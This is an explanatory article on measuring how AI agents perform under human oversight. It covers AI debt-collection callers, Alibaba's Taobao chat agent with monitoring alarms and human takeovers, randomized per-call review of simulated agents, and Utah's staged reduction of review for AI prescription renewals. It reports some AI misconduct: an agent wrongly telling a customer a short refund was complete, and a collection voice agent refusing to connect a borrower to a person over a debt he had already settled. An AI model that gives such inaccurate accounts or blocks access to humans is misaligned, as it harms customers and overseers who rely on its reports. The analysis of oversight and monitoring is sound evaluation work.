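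The AI also looks better on cost when debts are small. A human call takes about the same paid time whether the borrower owes 300 yuan or 3,000, so replacing the caller saves more relative to a small debt. With callers' pay subtracted, the gap between the AI and human callers on debts around 300 yuan was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after about eight months. In the random test, with each debt weighted by its size, the AI was still 0.39 points behind after a year. The calculation excludes the costs of recruiting, training and managing callers and of developing the AI software.

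Starting with small debts is a sensible way to limit harm, but the lender could have concluded from those debts that the AI roughly paid for itself, then lost money by extending it to the rest.

### Why the AI collected less

Part of the gap arose because humans called more often than the AI. On day 2 of the random test, humans phoned each borrower 6.1 times on average and the AI 4.8 times. The lender assigns borrowers randomly to its human callers, some of whom habitually leave shorter intervals between calls than others. Choi and colleagues used this variation to estimate that the AI's longer intervals explain about 1.7 of the 8.8 points. The imbalance was greater around the 300-yuan cutoff, where humans called two to four times as often as the AI during the first 25 days.

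Human callers also put more pressure on people close to the borrower. Each borrower had named two "emergency contacts" when signing up, typically parents and colleagues, who have no legal duty to pay. Before April 2022, the share of calls going to these contacts by day 4 was 19 points higher for humans than for the AI in the random test. The lender then banned both humans and the AI from calling these contacts before day 5, and the AI's shortfall through day 4 fell from 13.3 to 9.4 points. The lender was upgrading the AI over the same period, so the ban may not explain the whole drop. Nor can the calls explain the whole gap, since the AI was already far behind on day 2, when almost nobody phoned emergency contacts.

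Calls to emergency contacts matter more for the long-run comparison between debts just above and just below 300 yuan. On day 10, about 17% of calls on debts just above that cutoff went to emergency contacts, compared with 1.5% just below it, so the comparison partly measures the effect of calling those contacts.

Borrowers were also less likely to promise the AI that they would pay. In the first call answered on day 2, 65% of borrowers who talked to a human promised to pay, compared with 44% of those who talked to the AI. These figures aren't quite comparable, because humans counted promises to pay by the end of the next day, while the AI counted only same-day promises. But payments were also lower after talking to the AI, with 27% of borrowers paying something the same day, compared with 45% after talking to a human. Borrowers also kept fewer of their promises to the AI. Of those who had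 promised it payment, 34% paid that day, compared with 54% of those who had promised a human.

The study contains one small count of actual mistakes. A research assistant, who didn't know how the AI had classified each call, read 100 transcripts that the AI had marked as containing a promise and 100 that it had not. The assistant disagreed with 16 of the first group and 5 of the second. Since the AI marked 44% of calls as promises, the weighted error rate is

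$$0.44 \times 16\% + 0.56 \times 5\% \approx 10\%.$$

This error rate covers one narrow task within the call. It doesn't include the times the AI misinformed a borrower, pressed someone who had already paid, or failed to understand a plea for help.

### Newer AI callers

AI collection has spread since then. PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (December 2026) reports that AI is starting to arrange payments for late borrowers under rules set by lenders, while staff review cases where the borrower still can't afford the terms. But no published trial seems to have randomly assigned overdue debts to language-model callers and then tracked repayment for months.

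Most research on language models in debt collection doesn't measure whether real borrowers pay. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, trained a voice agent for Thai collection calls and tested whether it could follow legal procedures it hadn't seen in training, such as confirming that it was speaking to the debtor before mentioning the debt. *Everyone is unique* (2026) introduces a benchmark for negotiating debts with borrowers of varied personalities, on which most models succeeded less than 75% of the time.

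Field experiments on related tasks suggest that newer systems might do much better than the lender's did. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent or a human recruiter. Those the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer. The experiment's preregistration, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), describes the agents as an application of large language models. But human recruiters still made every hiring decision, and job applicants want the conversation to go well, whereas people who can't pay a bill mostly want it to end.

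Asking for donations is closer to collecting a debt, since the other person has to give up money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave people a £1 bonus and had either an AI or a professional canvasser try to persuade them to donate it. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

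These conversations were typed. In related experiments on political opinions, the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed, and a phone call imposes a similar limit. When the researchers offered participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. Unlike the lender's borrowers, these participants showed no sign of lasting damage from the AI.

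*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* provides the most direct contrary evidence, from two randomized field experiments with a loan-collection firm. The AI outperformed human workers by 49% to 94% when the emotion it displayed suited the situation. It didn't disclose that it was an AI in these experiments, whereas the Chinese lender's borrowers could hear that they were talking to a machine.

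That difference could matter a great deal. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Luo and colleagues in which an undisclosed AI sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did. When the AI said at the start of the call that it was an AI, its success rate was 80% lower. A test with an undisclosed AI may therefore poorly predict the results of a service that has to disclose it. What the company owes the people it calls is a separate question.

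Repayment can also be a misleading measure of success. Futurism, drawing on a WIRED story, describes an American who was pursued by a collection company's voice agent over a $266 dispute with a former landlord. He had already settled the dispute, but the agent at first refused to connect him to a person. When he later reached one, that person confirmed he was right. If he had given in and paid again, the call would have counted as a success in a study that measured only money collected.

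## Alibaba: an AI agent on the customer chats judged suitable for it

The Chinese lender compared AI callers with human ones. In August 2024, Alibaba tested an arrangement closer to what many companies now use, in which an AI agent deals with customers while a worker watches and can step in. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) describes the experiment, which ran on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao.

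As in an unsupervised holdout, the agent sent messages without anyone's approval, and Alibaba chose at random which workers would get the agent. But people could take over any chat from the agent, and they took over most of them. The experiment therefore measures how well the agent and its supervisors did together, and it can't give the error rate of the agent working alone.

### How the experiment worked

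Taobao had about 38,000 customer service workers, who worked remotely and were paid per chat. A large language model judged which incoming chats the AI agent could handle, according to *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, part of a co-author's university. Eligible chats concerned standardized problems, more than half of them about payments. Of the 680,676 chats in the data, 39,432 (5.8%) were eligible.

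Alibaba assigned 647 workers by employee ID, 302 to the treatment group and 345 to the control group. For the first two weeks of August, workers in both groups handled all their chats themselves. From August 15 to 31, the agent handled the treated workers' eligible chats under their supervision, and the workers handled the ineligible ones. Control workers continued to handle all their chats. The sorting by eligibility also covered the control workers' chats, so Wang and colleagues could compare eligible chats between the two groups.

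Two programs monitored the agent's chats. One checked for signs of frustration or doubt in the customer's messages, and the other checked for requests that had moved beyond what the agent could do. Either could hand the chat to the supervising worker, who could also take over unprompted. After a takeover, the worker finished the chat.

(Alibaba gave the system to all its workers on September 1, the day after the experiment ended. It counts a repeat contact if the customer returns with the same issue within seven days, so it didn't yet have complete figures for the final week.)

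### Faster chats, lower ratings

Wang and colleagues compare the change in each treated worker's results after August 15 with the change among control workers. They report that eligible chats became 16.8% shorter, but this figure is a difference in natural logarithms and corresponds to a reduction of about 15.5%. The table gives the converted percentages.

| Effect of the agent | Eligible chats | Ineligible chats | All chats |
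|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −15.5% | −1.8% | −3.1% |
| Repeat contacts, in percentage points | +2.3 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Customer rating, on a scale of 1 to 5 | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055 (not significant) |

The 0.412-point drop in the ratings of eligible chats is large, with a 95% interval of about 0.19 to 0.64. This intention-to-treat estimate compares the groups as Alibaba assigned them, so it includes chats that a person took over after the agent's second message.

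The agent may well have left a few more problems unsolved, judging by repeat contacts. The change in repeat contacts was not statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 5.2. When Wang and colleagues averaged the data by worker and hour instead of by worker and day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points.

### The chats that nobody took over

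Wang and colleagues split the agent's chats by how they ended to see where the ratings fell. They paired each chat with a similar eligible chat that a control worker had handled from start to finish, for a total of 11,069 pairs.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts, in points | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 | −0.007 |
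| Software flagged an unhappy customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.928 |
| Supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 | −0.524 |
| No takeover | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 | −0.858 |

The last row looks like an unsupervised slice that formed without anyone planning it. In 35% of the chats, the agent worked alone to the end, with neither the software nor the supervisor stepping in. It took about half as long as a person, and customers came back with the same problem no more often. But ratings in these chats fell by 0.858 points, which accounts for about two-thirds of the total fall in ratings.

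The chats the agent finished alone don't reveal its standalone error rate, because people took over the difficult ones. Suppose the agent starts 1,000 eligible chats, and graders find mistakes in 35 of the 350 that nobody took over, an error rate of 10%. Its standalone error rate could be anywhere from 3.5%, if it would have finished the other 650 correctly, to 68.5%, if it would have got them all wrong. The true rate is probably above 10%, since people and software tended to remove chats that were going badly, but we can't tell from the records how far above.

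The comparison with human-handled chats has a related weakness. Alibaba randomized the workers, but not which chats ended in a takeover. Wang and colleagues matched chats on twelve kinds of information, including the type of issue, the customer's history, the worker's past performance and the tone of the first message, but a takeover depended on what happened after that message. Two customers may open with the same polite question about a failed payment, and later one is satisfied while the other is demanding a refund for something else. The 35% are mostly chats with customers like the first, while their human-handled matches include both kinds. This probably makes the agent look better than it was, although the 35% could also include customers who quietly gave up, since they would have caused no alarm.

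Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable, which means selecting cases by something the treatment can affect. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recommends avoiding this as a rule of thumb. For this reason, Choi and colleagues' debt-collection comparison left out late payments that were both larger and the third or later.

Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre (2025), in *Post-treatment problems*, show how much can be learned without matching. The effect on all eligible chats is an average over two groups: the 35% that would end without a takeover if the agent handled them, and the 65% that wouldn't. If *a* and *b* are the effects on ratings in these two groups, and customers in both are equally likely to leave a rating, then

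$$0.35\,a + 0.65\,b = -0.412.$$

Random assignment gives us only the right-hand side. If takeovers fully protected ratings, *b* is zero and *a* is about −1.18. If both groups suffered equally, *a* is −0.41. The matched estimate of −0.858 lies between these, and it is a reasonable guess, but it depends on the matching having worked. (The four matched rating effects, weighted by their shares, average −0.45, close to the randomized result of −0.41. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because errors in opposite directions would cancel out.)

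### What an arm without takeovers would have added

Alibaba could have settled much of this by switching takeovers off in a random share of eligible chats. The treated workers had 11,507 eligible chats in the second half of August, so a random tenth would have given graders about 1,150 complete, unassisted chats to check. If the graders had found mistakes in 20% of them, the margin of error would have been about 2.3 percentage points.

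The system could have kept the alarms running in this arm and recorded each one without acting on it. At the rates in the experiment, software would have flagged roughly 600 of the 1,150 chats, and Alibaba would have seen how many of those the agent went on to resolve. Alibaba needed that number because people took over from the agent in 65% of the chats that the sorting model had judged suitable for it. Either the sorting was poor or the alarms went off too easily, and the published results fit both explanations.

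The same arm would have shown whether takeovers helped. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, told Tuck School of Business that a human rescue "may not be effective at all" once a customer is upset. Wang and colleagues found that workers who took over these chats sent about 8.9 messages, compared with 10 after a technical alarm, and suggest that the workers had given up hope of rescuing the chat. But the 0.928-point fall in ratings comes from comparing these chats with ones that a person handled from the start. Nobody saw how the upset customers would have rated the service if the agent had carried on. Their ratings might have fallen by two points, in which case the takeovers helped a good deal.

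If Alibaba planned to keep the alarms after the rollout, it should have switched off only the supervisors' unprompted takeovers, to measure the error rate of the agent and its alarms together. It would also have had to randomize whole chats, because removing single actions from review measures something else.

The share of chats needing a takeover has presumably fallen since 2024. Caixin Global (2025) reports that Taobao's AI customer service handled 300 million interactions during the 2025 Double 11 shopping festival and resolved a significant portion of them without a person. These figures don't show how many of the answers were right.

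### Ratings and repeat contacts

The two measures of quality conflict most for the chats the agent finished alone. Customers rated these chats far lower but did not come back more often. Wang and colleagues think the agent solved problems about as well as people did but communicated in a way customers liked less.

An earlier experiment at Taobao gives this some support. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied an assistant that suggested messages to workers, who could send, edit or ignore them. Among 5,940 fairly new workers, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.042 points and left repeat contacts unchanged. So ratings rose when a person chose what to send and fell when the agent wrote to customers directly, while repeat contacts showed no clear change either time. (The experiments covered different kinds of chats, so this isn't a clean comparison of the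 two ways of using AI.)

Another possibility is that repeat contacts are just an imprecise measure. Across all chats in the August experiment, 43% led to another contact within seven days, and many of those customers may have been asking about a delay that no reply could have fixed. The measure also misses customers who believe a wrong answer. In one chat that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a customer had paid 653 yuan and received a refund of only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The customer persisted, and a worker took over, found an unrefunded service fee and returned it. A customer who accepted the agent's answer would have lost the money, and Alibaba's records would have shown a short chat with no takeover and no repeat contact.

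Customers rated only 17% of chats, so their average rating of 3.57 may not be representative. The average across all chats would be 1.4 if every unrated chat had received a 1, and 4.8 if every one had received a 5.

Nobody expects anything so extreme, but silent customers do seem to differ from the others. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used a model to predict the missing ratings in another chat service and concluded that most customers who gave none were probably dissatisfied. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, had a language model read 8,880 support conversations at a consumer-goods company, where 6% of customers had left a rating. Satisfaction averaged 3.62 in the rated conversations, and the model put it at 2.91 across all of them. (Their employer sells this kind of analysis, and the model's scores matched customers' own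 only moderately well.)

Random assignment corrects for this only if the agent doesn't change who answers the survey. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (Yildiz, Safyan and Harper, 2019) simulated a product change that had no effect on satisfaction but raised the response rate from 9% to 15%. The share of satisfied customers among those who answered differed by 7 percentage points between the groups, only because different people answered.

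Wang and colleagues report that treated and control workers received ratings at similar rates across all their chats. Only about one in seventeen of those chats was eligible, so a difference among the eligible ones could easily go unnoticed. The sample sizes suggest there was one. Customers rated 23% of the chats in the pairs where software had flagged an unhappy customer, compared with 15% to 17% in the other pairs. If they rated the human-handled half at the usual 16% or so, they must have rated about 31% of the flagged chats. Annoyed customers were apparently more likely to leave a rating, which would exaggerate the fall in that row of the table.

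Grading avoids both problems. Graders who don't know who handled a chat can read a random sample from each group and mark whether the customer got the right answer. Wang and colleagues used a language model to score customers' moods and workers' effort, and checked its scores against human judgments, but they didn't report how often the agent was wrong.

### Better service on the chats people still handled

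The agent also affected ineligible chats, which it never handled. When treated workers handled these chats, ratings rose by 0.091 points and the chats became slightly shorter. Wang and colleagues attribute this to workers paying more attention to them. A Taobao worker typically has about three chats open at once, and treated workers switched away from their ineligible chats a little less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one.

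This is interference, in which handling one case changes the outcome of another. Ineligible chats outnumbered eligible ones by about sixteen to one, so a small gain in ratings on ineligible chats offset a large loss on eligible ones, and the estimated effect on ratings across all chats is slightly positive.

The size of the gain on ineligible chats is a bit surprising, because the agent took so little work off people. Workers handled around 45 chats on a working day, only two or three of them eligible, and people still had to finish most of those. Pay may have contributed, since workers seem to have earned a quality bonus only on ineligible chats under the new process. The 95% interval, from about 0.03 to 0.16, also allows for a much smaller effect.

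Alibaba randomized by worker rather than by chat, which avoided two problems caused by interference. If Alibaba had instead given every worker the agent for a random half of their eligible chats, the workers would have had more attention for the other half as well. If this had raised ratings in that half by the same 0.09 points, the agent would have appeared to lower ratings by 0.50 points instead of 0.41, because the comparison chats would have improved. Alibaba also could not have detected the gain on ineligible chats, because every worker would have had the agent.

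Comparing a slice drawn case by case from one team's work with the reviewed cases would have the same weakness, because the reviewers would have less to do and might check the remaining cases more carefully. The agent's own error rate is less affected, since it comes from counting mistakes within the slice.

Sharing staff can also make results worse. Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, model programs in which participants sometimes need help from a limited number of people. Adding participants makes little difference at first, but past a certain point they have to wait while others are helped, and the program becomes less effective. Takeovers could become less effective in the same way if Alibaba gave the agent many more chats without adding supervisors.

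### Counting workers instead of chats

Randomizing by worker reduces precision. The data contain 680,676 chats, but Alibaba made only 647 random assignments. If the treatment group happened to include a few unusually rude workers, each of them would affect about a thousand chats, and collecting more chats from the same people wouldn't fix that.

The usual correction is the design effect, which *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives as

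$$1 + (m-1)\times \text{ICC},$$

where *m* is the number of cases per group and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike cases in the same group are. With 1,052 chats per worker and an ICC of only 0.01, the design effect is about 11.5. In a simple comparison of the two groups, the 680,676 chats would then be worth about 59,000 independent ones, and the standard error would be 3.4 times as large as a naive calculation suggests.

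*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) recommends adjusting standard errors for clustering if the cases were sampled in groups or the treatment was assigned in groups. Alibaba assigned the agent by worker, so Wang and colleagues correctly clustered their standard errors by worker, which allows for similarity among one worker's chats. If Alibaba had taken a random sample of chats and randomized each chat separately, they would not have needed this adjustment.

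Comparing each worker with their own earlier results removes lasting differences between workers, so the penalty in this experiment was smaller than 3.4, but it still changed a conclusion. Treating all 115,243 ratings as independent would give a standard error of roughly 0.021 for the effect on ratings across all chats. The estimated gain of 0.055 points would then be 2.6 standard errors from zero, and Alibaba could have concluded that the agent made customers happier overall. With the correct standard error of 0.033, the gain is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, which could be due to chance.

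## Tool-call review: removing approval at random, one action at a time

At Alibaba, supervisors and monitoring software chose when to take a chat away from the agent, so nobody could tell how much the takeovers helped. In November 2026, Sawarni and colleagues at Stanford published a design that makes this choice at random. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the system makes a new random draw and either sends the call to a reviewer or executes it immediately.

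The experiments removed review from randomly chosen calls, but only in simulation. AI models played the customers, small models served as the agents, and another AI model reviewed the calls. A company therefore can't use the results to estimate how often its own agent would fail, but it can still use the design to find which calls most need review.

The idea comes from health research. In a micro-randomized trial, an app decides at random, often several times a day, whether to send someone a prompt, such as a suggestion to go for a walk. According to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021), these trials can show whether a prompt works and under what circumstances.

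### Three effects of a review

Suppose an agent handles every refund with two tool calls: it looks up the order, then pays the customer. The share of refunds that end correctly depends on which calls somebody reviews:

| Calls reviewed | Refunds that end correctly |
|---|---|
| Neither | 60% |
| Lookup only | 80% |
| Payment only | 80% |
| Both | 84% |

The two reviews often catch the same mistake. Reviewing the payment adds 20 points if nobody reviewed the lookup, but only 4 points if somebody did.

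The effect of reviewing the lookup therefore depends on how often the later payment is reviewed. If the payment has a 50% chance of review, reviewing the lookup raises success from 70% to 82%, or 12 points. If nobody reviews the payment, reviewing the lookup raises success from 60% to 80%, or 20 points. A company that always reviews both calls has a success rate 24 points higher than one that never reviews either.

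Sawarni and colleagues estimate all three of these quantities. For a single call, they define the effect of a review as

$$b(h;\pi) = E\left[\,Y(1;\pi) - Y(0;\pi) \mid H = h\,\right].$$

Here *h* is everything on record just before the draw, including the call the agent has proposed. $Y(1;\pi)$ is the outcome of the whole case if this call is reviewed, $Y(0;\pi)$ is the outcome if it isn't, and $\pi$ is the rule for reviewing later calls. So *b* is the average difference that reviewing this one call makes to the outcome of the case. For the lookup, *b* is 12 points if $\pi$ is the experiment's own random draws and 20 points if $\pi$ is to review no later calls. Sawarni and colleagues then average *b* over a group of calls, such as all order cancellations.

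For a review policy that applies from the start of a case to its end, the gain is

$$\Delta = V(\pi) - V(\pi_0),$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the average outcome under the policy and $\pi_0$ means never reviewing. If each case is simply right or wrong, $1 - V(\pi_0)$ is the agent's standalone error rate, which is 40% in the refund example.

### When later reviews stay random

The 12-point effect needs the fewest assumptions, because the experiment itself kept later reviews random. The analyst compares reviewed calls with unreviewed ones, using inverse probability weighting, and adds predictions to reduce the noise. Let *A* be 1 for a reviewed call and 0 otherwise, let *e* be the probability of review, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the predicted outcomes with and without review. Each call then contributes

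$$m_1 - m_0 + \frac{A}{e}\,(Y - m_1) - \frac{1-A}{1-e}\,(Y - m_0).$$

The last two terms correct the predictions. Suppose the model predicts 75% success with a review and 65% without one, but the true figures are 82% and 70%. The predictions alone imply an effect of 10 points. On average the corrections add 7 points and subtract 5, which gives the true effect of 12 points. A poor model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided the analyst fits the model on other runs and uses the actual review probabilities.

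Sawarni and colleagues list four conditions:

- The recorded outcome is the one that this particular sequence of reviews produces.
- Given what is on record, each draw is independent of how the case would otherwise have gone.
- Every assignment that the comparison needs has some chance of occurring.
- Reviewing a call in one case doesn't affect another case.

Random draws guarantee independence, and suitable probabilities give every assignment a chance of occurring, but neither prevents one case from affecting another. An AI reviewer doesn't tire from one call to the next, but a person who reviews calls all afternoon may get careless, in which case the reviews in one case affect those in the next.

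The measured effect of a review also depends on how often the experiment reviews actions. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, shows this for health prompts. If prompts do less good when they come close together, the measured effect of each one falls as the probability of sending them rises. In the refund example, if the payment has probability *p* of review, the effect of reviewing the lookup is 20 − 16*p* points, which is 12 points at a probability of 50% and 19.2 points at 5%. Two companies testing the same agent with the same reviewer could therefore get different but correct results if they review at different rates.

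### When no later review follows

To estimate what happens without later reviews, Sawarni and colleagues use every run and subtract the estimated effects of the later reviews, a method called a structural nested mean model. A company could instead look only at runs that had no later reviews, but there may be very few of these.

In the refund example, the analyst starts with the last call, the payment. Reviewing it adds 4 points if the lookup was also reviewed and 20 if it wasn't. Subtracting these effects lowers the average for refunds with both reviews from 84% to 80%, and the average for refunds with only a payment review from 80% to 60%. The runs now have the average outcomes they would have had without a payment review, so the effect of reviewing the lookup is 80 − 60 = 20 points.

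This works only if the model of the effects is right. Suppose the analyst assumes that reviewing the payment always adds the same amount, for which the best estimate is 12 points. After the analyst subtracts that amount, refunds with a reviewed lookup average 76% and the others average 64%. The lookup's effect then appears to be 12 points instead of 20, and more data wouldn't correct the error.

The same problem affects the standalone error rate. The formula for the success rate without any review is

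$$V(\pi_0) = E\left[\,Y - \sum_t A_t\, b(H_t;\pi_0)\right],$$

which takes the outcome of each run and subtracts the effect of every review in it. With the correct effects, this gives 60% in the refund example. With the analyst's two wrong estimates of 12 points, it gives 64%, and the error rate appears to be 36% instead of 40%. (A policy's gain needs the same kind of model, since $V(\pi)$ also requires adding the effects of reviews the policy would have made but the experiment didn't.) In a slice of whole cases, the organization could just count the errors.

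Qian avoids estimating what would happen without later prompts. A participant in a health trial may face hundreds of random draws, and Qian argues that models for this estimate then need either unrealistic assumptions or more parameters than the data can support. The objection is weaker for most agents, which make fewer calls per case. But it still applies to some degree, because the model for the retail experiment below used 24 features in each of four phases of a case, or 96 coefficients before redundant ones were removed.

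### Simulated shoppers

The retail experiment used τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated shoppers with their orders while following a store's rules. The agents were GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, both set to do little reasoning. An older OpenAI model wrote the shoppers' messages.

GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model set to reason at length, reviewed the calls. It read the store's rules, the conversation and the proposed call, but it couldn't look anything up in the store's database. It could approve the call, replace it, or suggest a question for the shopper. Each agent attempted 228 tasks ten times, for 2,280 complete runs from the first message to the end. Every proposed call had a 50% chance of review.

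GPT-5 nano did better on average when the reviewer checked a call, with later calls still reviewed at random. This was true both for calls that read information and for calls that changed something. The gains were clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but inconclusive for changing payment methods. Reviewing attempts to identify the customer also helped, plausibly because an agent that opens the wrong account may do everything afterwards correctly for the wrong person.

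Reviewing Claude Haiku 5.5's calls that read information made almost no difference on average, but it did help with the calls that fetched account details. A company that looked only at the average might have stopped reviewing those calls too.

Sawarni and colleagues also checked whether the models could predict the gains from review policies. They chose nine policies for GPT-5 nano, each of which reviewed every call of one kind and no others, and ran the agent 456 times under each. All nine policies did better than never reviewing, both in the models' predictions and in the direct runs. The 95% intervals for the predicted and measured gains overlapped for all nine, and the measured gain fell inside the predicted interval for eight.

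This is encouraging, but the check wasn't very demanding. If the unreviewed agent succeeded about half the time, and the comparison without review had 456 runs, as each policy did, each directly measured gain would have a margin of error of roughly 6.5 points, so the model could be wrong by several points without anyone noticing. The method's advantage is that it needs fewer runs. Testing the nine policies directly took 4,104 runs, not counting the comparison, while the models used the same 2,280 runs for all nine and could reuse them for a tenth policy.

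The intervals also treat all 2,280 runs as independent, although the runs come from only 228 tasks. The intervals may be too narrow for estimating how much review would help with new tasks.

### One timestamp tool

In the other review experiment, the same two agents used ToolSandbox, a benchmark that simulates a phone with contacts, messages and reminders. Each agent completed 3,096 runs, again with GPT-6 Luna as the reviewer. The outcome was the benchmark's score, which gives partial credit.

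For GPT-5 nano, reviewing a tool call for time and calculations raised the final score by an estimated 1.8 points, but the result was inconclusive (95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8). Within that category, reviewing a call to one tool that converts a date and time into a timestamp raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6. Both estimates assume that later reviews stay random.

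The evidence for reviewing only timestamps in this category is thin. Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 overlapping groups of calls, and their intervals don't correct for the number of comparisons. Even if review never helped, about one of the 49 groups would have an interval entirely above zero by chance. The interval for the timestamp tool also includes 1.8, the estimate for the whole category. Sawarni and colleagues treat the result as a candidate for a separate trial, planned in advance, which seems right.

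They also acknowledge that they tested fairly small models on benchmarks that may already be too easy for stronger ones. In both experiments, the reviewer was much more capable than the agent, which probably makes review look more useful than it would if a company already used its best model as the agent. An employee tired from approving hundreds of calls a week would presumably help less than GPT-6 Luna did.

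### How often a whole case goes unreviewed

With per-action randomization, a six-call case in which each call has a 50% chance of review runs wholly unreviewed only one time in 64. If the retail runs had all been that long, only about 36 of the 2,280 would have shown the agent working alone. Lowering the review probability to 5% helps a lot, because about 74% of six-call cases then run unreviewed:

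| Calls in the case | 90% review probability | 50% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 4 | 90% |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 64 | 74% |
| 16 | Practically never | 1 in 65,536 | 44% |

Sixteen calls is a realistic number. Arena, a company that ranks AI models using real people's work, reported about 16.5 tool calls per session in one week of its Agent Arena service. It assigns each session a model at random and then leaves that choice alone, so its data show how whole sessions turn out with each model. (It compares models, not levels of human review.)

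A 5% review probability removes review from nearly every call, though, so it isn't a cautious way to start. A careful organization would rather start by removing review from 10% of the work. If it does this call by call, it can expect one case in a million to go entirely unreviewed. If it instead selects 10% of cases and removes review from every call in them, 1,000 of every 10,000 cases go entirely unreviewed. Both approaches leave the same number of calls unreviewed if all cases are the same length.

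Longer cases are also less likely to run without any review, which can make the agent look too good. Suppose half the cases need two calls and the agent gets 2% of them wrong, while the other half need ten calls and it gets 20% wrong. Its standalone error rate is 11%. But if each call has a 50% chance of review, nearly all the wholly unreviewed cases are short, and their error rate is only about 2.1%. With a 5% chance, it is 9.2%. Weighting each unreviewed case by the inverse of its probability of going unreviewed corrects this on average, but at 50% each long one would count 1,024 times. Randomizing once per case instead of once per call gives long and short cases the same chance of going unreviewed.

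### When to randomize single actions

A company that plans to keep some review can use per-action randomization to decide which calls should get it. *MCMTC* (Nahum-Shani, Dziak and Wetter, 2022), a guide to choosing trial designs for health apps, recommends an ordinary randomized trial for testing a complete package and considers repeated randomization when the open question is when to provide a component. By analogy, removing review altogether is a complete package, so the company should test it on whole cases. Per-action randomization suits questions about when to review, such as whether to check cancellations but not lookups.

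A per-action result can still mislead if the company then applies it to every call. *Designing Multi-Arm Experiments for Global Average Treatment Effects Under Partial Interference* (Offer-Westort and Dimmery, 2021) describes how Facebook encountered this in 2018 while tuning its video player. Facebook wanted one configuration for everybody. In one experiment it chose a configuration separately for each video a user saw, and in another it gave all of a user's videos the same one. The effects on stalling were about 1.5 times as large in the first experiment as in the second.

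The likely reason is that a user's videos share one internet connection. A video that loads a lot of data in advance plays more smoothly when the user's other videos load less, but after a rollout every video would load more. An agent's calls within a case are also linked, because each one builds on what the earlier calls found or changed.

The video-by-video estimates were also about three times as precise, so finer randomization isn't always worse. If randomizing by video exaggerates every effect by about half, its typical error is still smaller than the per-user test's for effects up to about twice the per-user test's standard error. Offer-Westort and Dimmery suggest using finer randomization to narrow down the options, then confirming the winner with coarser randomization if the company needs an unbiased estimate.

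They also propose designs in between, in which the experimenter first draws a separate probability for each group and then uses it to assign the items within that group. An organization could adapt this by leaving 10% of eligible cases wholly unreviewed, randomly deciding whether to review each call in another 10%, and reviewing every call in the rest. With 10,000 eligible cases, it would get 1,000 complete unreviewed runs for counting errors and another 1,000 cases for learning which calls benefit from a review.

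### When a case is too small a unit

Many customers write in more than once, so an agent's mistake in an unreviewed case can lower the ratings of the reviewed group. Suppose an agent without review wrongly tells a customer that an item can't be returned. The customer writes again the following week, and this time the random draw sends the case to a reviewer, who fixes the problem. The company now has records of one unreviewed case, which may look successful if nobody grades it, and one reviewed case with an annoyed customer. After a full rollout, there would be no reviewer the second time, and the customer might get the same wrong answer again.

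If customers often return, or if the outcome is measured per customer instead of per case, such as whether they close their account, the company should assign each customer to a group once and keep all their cases in it. It can make the assignment permanent by computing it from the customer's account number.

Assigning whole customers reduces precision somewhat, as assigning whole workers did at Alibaba. If 1,000 cases come from 400 customers with 2.5 cases each, and the intracluster correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 1.3 and the slice gives about as much precision as 770 independent cases. That loss is small enough to accept if effects do carry over. If few customers return within the test period, assigning individual cases is simpler and gives nearly the same result.

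Reviewers may also adapt to how much they review. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, study a related problem in people who receive advice from an algorithm. Only 51 of the 274 randomized trials they examined dealt with how people change after repeated exposure. In one of their models, people agree with the algorithm more often as they see more of its advice. Suppose advice raises agreement by 10 points immediately and by another 20 points after long, constant exposure. A trial that shows advice for a random half of decisions gives people only half the exposure, so the measured effect would be about 20 points, while a full rollout would eventually produce 30.

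A similar error could arise with human review. If reviewers are more careful when they check only half of the calls, the test will overstate how much full review achieves. To measure this effect, the organization would need to have some reviewers or teams check a larger share of their calls than others do.

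## Utah: prescription renewals released from review in stages

Stripe, the Chinese lender, Alibaba and the Stanford researchers all used random assignment. Utah is testing the main alternative, which is to reduce human review after set numbers of patients. An AI system began handling prescription renewal requests there in January 2026. For the first 250 patients, doctors check its decisions before any renewal reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check the renewals after they reach the pharmacy, and from then on they check only a sample.

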